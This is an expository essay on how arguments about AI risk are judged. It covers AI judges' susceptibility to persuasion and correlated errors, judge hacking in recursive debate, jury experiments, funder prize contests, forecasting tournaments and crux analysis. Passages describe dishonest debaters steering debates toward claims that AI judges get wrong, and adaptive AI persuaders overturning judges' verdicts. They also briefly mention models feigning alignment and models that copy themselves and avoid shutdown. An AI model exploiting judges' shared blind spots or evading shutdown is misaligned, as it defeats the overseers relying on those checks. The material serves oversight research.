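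It is also unclear how much weight one expert's dissent should carry. Van Inwagen once believed there was a compelling argument for Church's Thesis, a claim about which mathematical functions a mechanical procedure can compute. When he learned that the respected mathematician László Kalmár doubted the thesis, he went "back to zero". If every argument needs unanimous expert approval, one mistaken expert can cause a good argument to be rejected.

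AI models are by far the cheapest judges. In their debate experiments, Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from AI models. The same model can also judge two versions of an argument without remembering the first when it sees the second, which is impossible for a person.

A model that judges one kind of task well may judge another badly. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges. The models first judged whether solutions to problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning were correct, using a reference answer. The best, Phi-4, was right 89.6% of the time. When the models instead rated the quality of conversations, Phi-4 came ninth, while a related model trained for reasoning came first. Arguments about alignment are more like the conversations because they have no reference answer. The conversation ranking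 only measured agreement with two larger AI models, so even the top-ranked model may not have been a good judge by human standards.

### How firmly AI judges hold their verdicts

A judge in a long exchange also has to withstand pressure. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The models judged borderline cases on questions such as whether a reply was unsafe, a comment was toxic, or an AI had written a text. They gave either a binary verdict or a rating from 1 to 5.

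The researchers first made changes that shouldn't matter. They repeated the question, added a string of random characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments. Depending on the model, this changed 2% to 9% of verdicts. Then they challenged each judge's verdict for up to ten turns. These are the average results for two-way verdicts:

| Challenge | Verdicts changed after one turn | After ten turns |
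|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| A counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| An appeal to expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| An invented consensus against the judge | 32.3% | 43.5% |
| All four of these in random order | 21.7% | 37.1% |
| An AI persuader that adapts to the judge's replies | 30.5% | 54.5% |

The counterargument gave the judge an actual reason to reconsider, but it changed fewer verdicts than the false report that three independent reviewers disagreed. Ratings from 1 to 5 were steadier at first, partly because only a change of two or more points counted. By the tenth turn, though, the AI persuader had changed 44.5% of the ratings too.

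Where the researchers had correct labels, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under the scripted challenges went from right to wrong, as did 70% under the AI persuader. So the pressure made judges less accurate overall. This doesn't show that they found false claims more convincing than true ones, because the challenger always opposed the judge's first verdict. If a judge is right 70% of the time at first and then gives way at random, 70% of the changes will be from right to wrong.

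Judges that were steady in one test were not always steady in another. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest verdicts when the researchers altered only irrelevant details (2%), but changed 44% under sustained pressure. Across all six kinds of challenge, Grok-4.1 Reasoning kept 81% of its verdicts on average and GPT-5 kept 42%. Judges were especially unsteady when deciding whether an AI had written a text. They had nothing to check and had to rely on style, as they do with many arguments about future AI systems.

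The researchers chose hard cases. On an ordinary sample from one of the datasets, the scripted challenges changed verdicts less often, by 5 to 13 percentage points, but the AI persuader did about as well as it had on the hard cases. The researchers didn't test people in the same way, so the study doesn't show whether human judges would be harder to persuade. Unlike in a debate, no second speaker defended the judges' original verdicts.

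Disagreement among the nine models was the best warning sign that was easy to check. When they were divided about an item before any challenge, their verdicts on it were more likely to change later. An evaluator with several judges can therefore see which verdicts to distrust, and might also hope that a majority vote will correct individual mistakes.

### The arithmetic of majority votes

If three judges vote independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

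P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges are each independently right with probability p = 60%, their majority is right with probability 21.6% + 43.2% = 64.8%. For p = 40%, it is 6.4% + 28.8% = 35.2%. A majority vote is therefore more accurate than a single judge when p is above 50% and less accurate when p is below 50%. The difference grows with the size of the panel, and with nine judges the figures are 73.3% and 26.7%. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, now called the Condorcet jury theorem, in 1785.

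The theorem needs the judges to make their mistakes independently. If all three always vote alike, the majority is right exactly as often as any one of them. A subtler problem arises when some questions mislead everyone. If half of the questions are easy, so that each judge is right 90% of the time, and half involve a tempting falsehood, so that each is right only 40% of the time, one judge is right 65% of the time overall. A panel of nine is right on 99.9% of the easy questions and 26.7% of the misleading ones, for an average of 63%, which is slightly worse than one judge. Someone who knew only the 65% figure and assumed independence would expect the panel to be right 83% of the time.

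### Correlated mistakes

AI judges share many mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For each pair, Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct.

To measure how independent the judges were, Kohli recorded where each one went wrong and calculated the average correlation φ between the errors of two judges. A standard formula from survey statistics then converts k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

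effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9/4.13). At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 (1/0.391). The first five judges provided 90% of the nine-judge figure.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, but Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

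| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Independent judges (estimate) | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing sentences, first dataset | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| Comparing sentences, second dataset | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

Using models from different companies didn't make the judges' errors independent. The most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the estimate for independent judges. That figure excludes one unstable method, which did better on one task and worse on another.

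Some of the shared "mistakes" may be cases where the human majority was wrong or the sentences were ambiguous. But the panel was no more independent on the last task, which had definite answers. Kohli estimates that small groups of human annotators provide four to six effective votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. An evaluator can't replace the panel with its best member, because identifying that member requires correct answers.

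### Judge hacking and the case for juries

Shared mistakes are especially dangerous when a speaker is looking for them. Barnes and Christiano, as well as Brown-Cohen and colleagues, developed recursive forms of debate in which the speakers narrow their dispute to one small claim and the judge rules on that. A dishonest speaker can try to steer the dispute towards a claim the judge gets wrong.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) examine this danger in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues on theoretical grounds that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce the risk. Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure, because a judge who is right about 95% of claims offers little protection if debaters can choose to end on one of the other 5%. Voudouris and colleagues instead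 stress accuracy on the worst claims a dishonest debater could reach.

A jury might help if its members make different mistakes. If each of three judges is wrong on 5% of claims, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 0.7%. The dishonest speaker then has far fewer claims to exploit and has to search harder to find one. If the three judges share all their errors, the figure stays at 5%. Voudouris and colleagues therefore expect larger panels to be useless against biases their members share.

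They leave four questions about jury design open: whether to weight votes by confidence, how to make members diverse, whether members should talk to each other, and whether to mix people with AI models. Carro and colleagues tested all four.

### People and AI models as judges of debates

Carro and colleagues ran debates in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both the true and the false statement about a subject such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). Each side had three turns of at most 100 words. The human judges were English speakers recruited online. About half began with a correct general belief about the subject, and the rest with a false one. Each judge read one debate or questioned one consultant, and some then discussed the question in a group.

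| Human judges | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| One judge, debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| People who then talked in a group | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person who then talked with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
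| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

Only the gains for a single judge after a debate and for the two kinds of vote were statistically significant. The consultant made judges more confident but no more accurate.

Debate probably helped single judges less than their 16-point gain suggests. They started almost 9 points below the 50% that guessing would give, so a debate that only made them unsure enough to guess would have raised their accuracy by that much. They ended less than 8 points above chance. The consultancy judges started 10 points higher, which also makes the two groups' gains hard to compare.

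Carro and colleagues calculated the votes by combining the answers of people who had judged debates in other conditions, rather than running separate experiments. The confidence-weighted vote had the highest final accuracy, but it also started higher, and both kinds of vote gained 19.4 points. Still, in the debate and group conditions, judges who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right more often (74.0%) than judges overall (61.3%). Group discussion afterwards did not significantly improve accuracy, whether the other members were people or AI models.

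The AI judges gave mixed results. Most already had strong knowledge of the subjects, so they had less room to improve. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other large models showed no significant change.

Carro and colleagues then told some AI judges to hold a true general belief about the subject and others to hold a false one, and grouped them into panels of three or seven. The uniform panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The diverse panels mixed five models and gave each judge a different personal background. Discussion raised accuracy in diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. In uniform panels of seven, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. Requiring a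 uniform panel of three to reach a consensus significantly reduced accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

The uniform panels failed largely because judges gave in to the majority. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, 25% of judges in the minority switched sides during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. Lone dissenters who were right switched more often than those who were wrong (25.8% against 17.7%), despite having reported more confidence. In diverse panels this pattern reversed. Among panels of seven, 11.1% of minority judges who were right gave up the correct answer, while 27.8% of those who were wrong adopted it.

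The researchers suggest that false positions may have been more persuasive in the uniform panels. Another possible explanation is the instructions, which told each judge to keep an assigned belief but revise it for good reasons. The judges with false beliefs may have followed the first part more strictly. The diverse panels differed from the uniform ones in both their mix of models and their invented backgrounds, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Carro and colleagues also didn't test voting in diverse panels, which would have been the most direct test of the proposal for juries.

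The debates were fairly easy to judge. Each depended on a fact about a little-known subject and required no long chain of reasoning, and the researchers wrote the statements without having specialists check them. Because the debaters had to defend assigned statements, they couldn't steer towards a claim that the judges were likely to get wrong. The results therefore show how juries do on average, but not how they would do against the kind of debater that worries Voudouris and colleagues.

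### Who appoints the judge

Carro and colleagues open their paper with the trial lawyers' maxim that cases are won or lost in jury selection. Both sides in a trial help choose the jury, but the person who designs an evaluation of alignment arguments usually chooses the judges too, and can unintentionally choose favourable ones.

The choice of judges can by itself determine whether an argument succeeds. An argument that doubles a judge's odds raises their confidence in the conclusion from 40% to 57%, or from 20% to 33%. If success means ending above 50%, the argument succeeds with judges who start at 40% and fails with those who start at 20%. An evaluator who recruits judges on a forum about AI risk could therefore get the opposite result from one who recruits economists, even if both use the same text.

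Testing the candidates first can mislead as well. Suppose an evaluator tests nine AI models on 50 questions with known answers, and each model would be right 60% of the time in the long run. The best one will score about 70% by luck, and the evaluator will expect too much of it. A second test on new questions would reveal this. If the questions have no answer key, the evaluator may instead choose the model whose verdicts seem most sensible, which tends to be the one that shares the evaluator's opinions.

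Convenience can also bias the choice of judge, because a developer is likely to use its own models as both speakers and judges. In *Jagged Judges*, Claude Opus 4.6 changed 70% of the verdicts when it was trying to persuade itself, but 47% when the judge came from another company. Grok-4.1 Reasoning showed the opposite pattern, changing 19% when the judge was itself and 36% when the judge came from another company. A developer that hasn't run this test can't know whether its own model is a lenient or a strict judge.

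The evaluator can influence the result even after the judges have voted, by deciding whose votes to count. It is reasonable to exclude people who didn't read the argument or plainly misunderstood it, but an evaluator who likes the argument will find it easier to believe that those who rejected it misunderstood it. Ballantyne is right that a good argument can fail because of its audience, but an evaluator can easily use the same point to excuse a bad argument.

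Evaluators could prevent the last problem by choosing the judges and setting the rules for excluding them before the arguments arrive. Appointing some judges from outside would help with the other problems, as the Future Fund tried to do when it arranged for a panel of forecasters to check its own judges' decisions. Evaluators could also let each side reject some candidates, as lawyers do with potential jurors. Neither side could then fill the panel with allies, but each would probably start by rejecting anyone who had published an opinion on the question, and those are often the people who know most about it.

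## Prizes, tournaments and adversarial collaborations on AI risk

In September 2022 the Future Fund published its credences about AI risk and offered up to $1.5 million for an essay that changed them, with the Fund itself as the judge. Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest, wrote that better answers could change how the Fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars, and that outsiders had not examined its assumptions closely enough. The Fund also wanted to test large prizes as a way of buying knowledge.

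### The Future Fund's credences and prizes

Three of the Fund's credences were open to challenge, two of them about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The Fund defined AGI as AI that transforms the world about as much as programs would if they could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

| Claim | The Fund's credence | Moves that earned $500,000 | Moves that earned $1.5 million |
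|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and dies out or loses much of its potential | 15% | Down to 7% or up to 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | Down to 10% or up to 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | Down to 30% | None |

The credences were Beckstead's own, not necessarily those of colleagues or funders. They were betting odds, so Beckstead would have been roughly indifferent between betting for and against a claim at the stated probability.

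Some smaller prizes didn't require an entry to change a judge's mind. The Fund offered $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard reference on one of the questions, and another $200,000 for one that became the standard critique of the Fund's position. It also promised at least six awards of $15,000 or $50,000 for the most useful entries.

Beckstead accepted that entrants might not trust people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk to admit that it was a mistake. The Fund therefore arranged for Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, to choose a second panel of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events a year or two away. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the large prizes and the Fund had refused it, the Fund would pay at least $200,000, to no more than one entrant per question. The panel was a limited check on the Fund,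 because it would read only entries that other people had upvoted or nominated, and winning with the panel paid much less than winning with the Fund.

### Which prizes a coherent judge could pay

The p/t limit from the prosecutor example gives the maximum probability of winning each prize. A coherent judge who starts at 15% can end above 75% with a probability of at most 0.15/0.75, or 20%. For a fall, the limit applies to the opposite claim. The Fund gave 85% to "no catastrophe", and its credence in catastrophe falls below 3% only if that 85% rises above 97%, which has a probability of at most 0.85/0.97, or 88%.

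| Claim | Prize | Highest chance of a large enough fall | Highest chance of a large enough rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, from 15% | $1.5 million | 88% | 20% |
| Catastrophe, from 15% | $500,000 | 91% | 43% |
| AGI by 2043, from 20% | $1.5 million | 82% | 27% |
| AGI by 2043, from 20% | $500,000 | 89% | 44% |
| AGI by 2100, from 60% | $500,000 | 57% | No prize |

These limits apply to the whole contest, however many essays the Fund read. If the Fund was coherent, the chance that its credence in catastrophe would ever pass 75% was at most 20%. The limits are upper bounds, not forecasts. The 88% limit could be reached only if the contest produced evidence that took the Fund either to 3% or to certainty of catastrophe.

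The two $1.5 million prizes for the first claim also required evidence of different strength. Moving the Fund from 15% to 75% required evidence 17 times as probable if the claim was true as if it was false, while moving it from 15% to 3% required evidence only 5.7 times as probable if the claim was false as if it was true. Someone with good evidence on both sides therefore had a financial reason to write the reassuring essay. An upper threshold of about 50% would have required the same strength of evidence in both directions.

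### Objections to the prize

Many readers objected before any prizes were awarded. Several said they didn't know which beliefs the Fund's view depended on. One had begun an essay arguing that the risk was high, but thought Beckstead had probably read the same arguments and must disagree because of a belief the essay wouldn't address. Beckstead replied that a good target was a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of several premises, and that an essay could argue for different probabilities.

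Another commenter doubted that the Fund was open to persuasion. Academic reviewers had already criticised the reports that Beckstead relied on for AI timelines and economic growth. One of them, the economist Dietrich Vollrath, put the probability of explosive growth at about zero. The commenter asked why these reviews had not changed the Fund's views, because without an answer entrants would have to guess what would persuade it. Others answered that some of the reviews had praised the reports and objected more to false precision than to the estimates.

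A third complaint was that a very large prize should go to an argument that persuades many people, not one that changes a single person's credence. In Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's terms, the Fund was paying for persuasion of a particular audience. Beckstead replied that the Fund used its own credences as the standard because they determined its spending, and that it didn't expect anyone else to treat its verdict as authoritative.

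The thresholds also drew criticism. If two essays each moved the Fund halfway to a threshold, perhaps neither would win, or only the one that the judges read last. An entrant with evidence on both sides had a reason to leave out one side. One commenter proposed paying a fixed sum for each unit of information, so that every update earned something. Another replied that an update a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much to a funder, because it changes few decisions and improves each only slightly. This supports paying in proportion to the square of an update's size, which also removes the gain from splitting information into small pieces. The Fund kept its thresholds, arguing that large changes have clearer consequences and are easier to recognise, but reserved the right to share a prize among entries that together crossed one.

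Beckstead did not promise to read every entry, and planned to rely partly on upvotes and on people the Fund trusted. One commenter pointed out that in another recent essay contest, half the winners had received almost no attention from forum readers. Another noted that some of the most useful arguments wouldn't qualify for a prize. For example, an essay showing that nobody can do much about AI risk might persuade the Fund to spend its money elsewhere without changing any of the three credences.

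Philosophers discussed the contest in the comments on Daily Nous' post *Change Their Minds, Win Money*. Daniel Weltman joked about promising to split the money with the judges if they adjusted their credences. Sam Duncan objected that a rich donor who pays for criticism still decides what people talk about, so even essays dismissing AI risk would draw attention away from problems such as climate change. Heather Douglas thought the Fund was asking the wrong questions.

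Nobody found out whether a $1.5 million prize would produce an argument that changed the Fund's mind, because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the contest closed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the Fund's main donor. The Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

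Open Philanthropy, another large funder of work on AI risk, started a similar contest in March 2023. It set no thresholds and asked for essays that informed a panelist's thinking. An essay could do this by changing the panelist's central estimate or how certain they were of it, clarifying a concept, or identifying a crux.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported 135 entries, six of which shared $225,000 in prizes. One of the two first prizes went to an argument that financial market prices don't reflect an expectation of transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI systems to suddenly become capable in ways that escape their training. A second-prize essay estimated a less than 1% chance that a model will, by default, pretend to be aligned.

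The judges didn't endorse every argument in these essays. They rewarded some entries for clearly defending conclusions the judges rejected, because a clear argument is easier for others to answer. They also thought a different panel might reasonably have chosen other winners.

Readers asked how much the winners had changed the funder's views, and some worried that Open Philanthropy had become less concerned about AI. A staff member replied that the essays together had not changed the judges' views much. The contest had asked for the best challenges to the organisation's views, so it was unsurprising that the winners were less worried than the judges. The rules avoided the problems of a threshold, but Open Philanthropy did not publish the judges' credences before and after reading, so an outsider can't tell which arguments changed anyone's mind.

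Open Philanthropy separately awarded the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Schukraft described the tournament's results as the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but had since recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

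The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. They estimated the probability of various disasters and answered shorter-term questions, in four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and revised their forecasts.
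3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to discuss their disagreements.
4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams, and its members could revise their own again.

Participants voted on which teammates had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the organisers paid the winners cash prizes. Because nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, the organisers paid people on long-run questions for predicting other forecasters' judgments. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) describes this method as a supplement to scoring accuracy.

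The participants wrote more than five million words of explanation. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, said in episode *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (2024) that "persuasion was largely a wash". The table gives the estimated probabilities that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| | AI experts | Superforecasters | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 6% | 0.5% | 5.5 | 2.54 |
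| Last stage | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 2.09 |

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters halved in percentage points but shrank by less than a fifth in log-odds. The narrowing came entirely from the experts, since the superforecasters moved away from the experts' original estimate. The experts may have become less worried because of the superforecasters' arguments, but Karger also mentions news at the time that people were paying more attention to AI safety. The change is statistically significant only if the forecasts are independent of one another, which is doubtful for people who had spent months on the same teams.

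Karger read the discussions as they happened. In one typical exchange, an expert based a forecast on the philosopher Toby Ord's book about existential risk, and a superforecaster answered that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Such exchanges made no progress. The discussions worked better when someone pointed out a specific fact that another person had forgotten. Karger also blames the format. Participants typed comments on a website, the organisers didn't require them to talk for a set number of hours, and no moderator looked for the source of a disagreement.

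*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, offers a less flattering explanation for why participants changed each other's minds so little. Bayesian reasoners who sifted the evidence carefully should have persuaded each other more, but participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, knowing that nobody could prove them wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were. These findings are consistent with that explanation, but also with people reasoning correctly from the same evidence and still disagreeing because they started with different background assumptions.

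The estimates may also have been unreliable. The organisers separately asked several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. After they showed these people the probabilities of eight to ten known rare events, the median fell to one in 30 million. This was a change by a factor of 600,000, compared with a factor of two for the experts after four months of argument. Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and might react less to such a list, but the organisers did not test this.

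### What happened to the forecasts

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
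| Scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Scores on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Someone who trusted both groups equally about AI progress in 2022 should have come to trust the experts nearly four times as much as the superforecasters based on the Olympiad result alone. That result doesn't show that the experts were also right about extinction. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both had been too optimistic about green technology. An algorithm that assumed no change did at least as well as the typical individual. People who forecast the short-term questions well were about as worried about long-term risks as people who forecast them badly. The next large group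 of questions resolves in 2030.

### Adversarial collaboration

Karger thought the tournament might have done better as an adversarial collaboration. In that format, each side has to show that it can describe the other's view fairly before the two agree on what evidence would change their minds. A neutral person often keeps the process on track.

Researchers ran adversarial collaborations before the method had that name. In the 1980s Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who had reached opposite conclusions about whether people work harder for goals they help to set, jointly designed experiments to settle the question. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did the most to promote the idea. In 2001 Kahneman, Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig published an adversarial collaboration on the error of rating two events together as more probable than one of them alone. They tested whether people still make this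 error when the question uses frequencies, such as "how many out of 100", instead of probabilities.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations about the experience. Most found it harder than ordinary research but thought the results were better. They rarely gave up their original theory, but often gained a more nuanced understanding of the problem. One wrote that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, so the survey leaves out collaborations that collapsed.

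People who disagree can change their minds more when they can run an experiment. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate*, two camps of psychologists disagreed about how people perceive the number of minority faces in a crowd. They used language models to extract the competing claims from their papers and suggest experiments, then refined and ran two of them. After they saw the results, the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. People who disagree about extinction by 2100 can't run a decisive experiment, so they have to look for an earlier event that would be evidence about it.

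### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute organised a search for such events in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, and all had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

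The skeptics questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere and read essays that argued for concern. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

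| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4, not because of anything the skeptics had said. One of those three went from 60% to 30%. Only one of the six cited something like an argument against the risk, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, so whether they moved up or down as a group depends on which average is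 used.

The two sides agreed on more than one would think from these numbers. The median skeptic thought there was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, the median skeptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. They disagreed mainly about timing. The concerned participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450.

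The disagreement reflected different starting points. The skeptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents when a more intelligent species, humans, arrived.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025 and covers two studies in this line of work. Its subtitle refers only to the limits of adversarial collaboration, whereas the 2024 report's subtitle referred to its "potential and pitfalls".

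### What a crux is worth

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. To rank them, the organisers needed to know how much each would change someone's mind on average, allowing for the chance that the event never happens. Let c be the probability that a person assigns to the event, a the person's credence in catastrophe if it happens, and b the credence if it doesn't. For a coherent person, the current credence is

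p = c × a + (1 − c) × b

Rosenberg and colleagues call the expected change in one person's beliefs the value of information. One standard formula, which gives the same percentages as their published example, measures uncertainty by entropy:

H(p) = −p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

value of information = H(p) − [c × H(a) + (1 − c) × H(b)]

An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all the uncertainty, H(p). Dividing a crux's value by H(p) therefore gives its value as a fraction of the oracle's. At least half of the participants on each side had a crux that was 5% to 10% as informative as the oracle. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two people.

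| | Concerned person | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Current credence in catastrophe (p) | 25% | 1% |
| Probability of the event (c) | 20% | 20% |
| Credence if it happens (a) | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Credence if it doesn't (b) | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Value compared with the oracle, by entropy | 5.2% | 9.3% |
| Value compared with the oracle, by squared movement | 4.7% | 1.4% |

The last row uses squared movement instead of entropy. The skeptic's crux looks much weaker on that measure, because a move from 1% to 3.37% is only 2.37 percentage points, even though it more than triples the odds.

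An event can be informative to both people without bringing them closer together. The organisers therefore also calculated a value of discrimination, the amount by which they could expect the gap between two people to change. With subscripts 1 and 2 for the two people, the expected gap is

c × |a₁ − a₂| + (1 − c) × |b₁ − b₂|

and the crux reconciles them to the extent that this is smaller than the current gap, |p₁ − p₂|. If the expected gap is larger, the event would drive them apart on average.

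Suppose both people assign the event the same probability, and the concerned person will remain the more worried of the two whatever happens. Each person's expected posterior equals their prior, so the expected gap between them equals the current gap. If one result would reverse which of them is more worried, the expected gap is larger than the current one. A crux can therefore bring them closer on average only if they disagree about how likely the event is.

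The project's best-known crux is whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find before 2030 that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger said in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that the skeptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but that it would raise their credence in catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

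Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concerned person gives the event a 40% chance, and would put the risk at 35% if it happened and 15% if it didn't. The gap between this person and such a skeptic is now about 23 points, and would grow to 34 if the event happened and shrink to 15 if it didn't. Using the average of their two probabilities for the event (20.5%), the expected gap is about 19 points. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the concerned person lowering their estimate if the event doesn't happen.

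For the median pair in the study, this crux would reduce the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 points, about 5%. No other question would reduce it much more, so most of the disagreement would remain even after the best evidence that the participants expected to see by 2030. The concerned participants' strongest cruxes tended to be about progress in alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that visibly seek power. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes for both groups.

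One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. The organisers think people would mostly take such a change as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. But treating a change as evidence could also delay it, if each member waits for the others to change their minds first.

### When an argument moves nobody

The 2023 project makes it less likely that the skeptics disagreed because they had never properly heard the case for concern. After weeks of reading and discussion, the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so neither group can expect another reading list to settle the matter.

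It is much harder to conclude that the arguments were bad. The skeptics' arguments also failed to move the concerned participants, so by that standard both sides had bad arguments. The organisers had also chosen the skeptics partly because their estimates were still low after a tournament full of arguments about AI risk, which makes them a poor sample for testing whether such arguments can persuade people.

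Suppose a good argument would change the mind of one of these skeptics 10% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time. If an onlooker starts out 50% confident that an argument is good, learning that it failed to persuade one skeptic should lower that confidence only to 90/(90 + 95), or 49%. Failing to persuade several independent judges would be stronger evidence, but these participants had talked to each other for weeks, so their judgments were not independent.

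A score based on belief change also gives no credit to an argument that persuaded the judge years earlier. Most of the concerned participants worked on AI safety and had presumably heard the main arguments for it before the project began. Their priors already reflected those arguments, so hearing them again should not have changed their beliefs.

Measuring changes in percentage points makes it easy to miss an effect on the skeptics, because their median started at only 0.10%. Evidence strong enough to multiply their median odds by ten would have raised it to about 1%, a change of less than one point. The median actually rose to 0.12%, which multiplied the odds by about 1.2, a small change on any scale.

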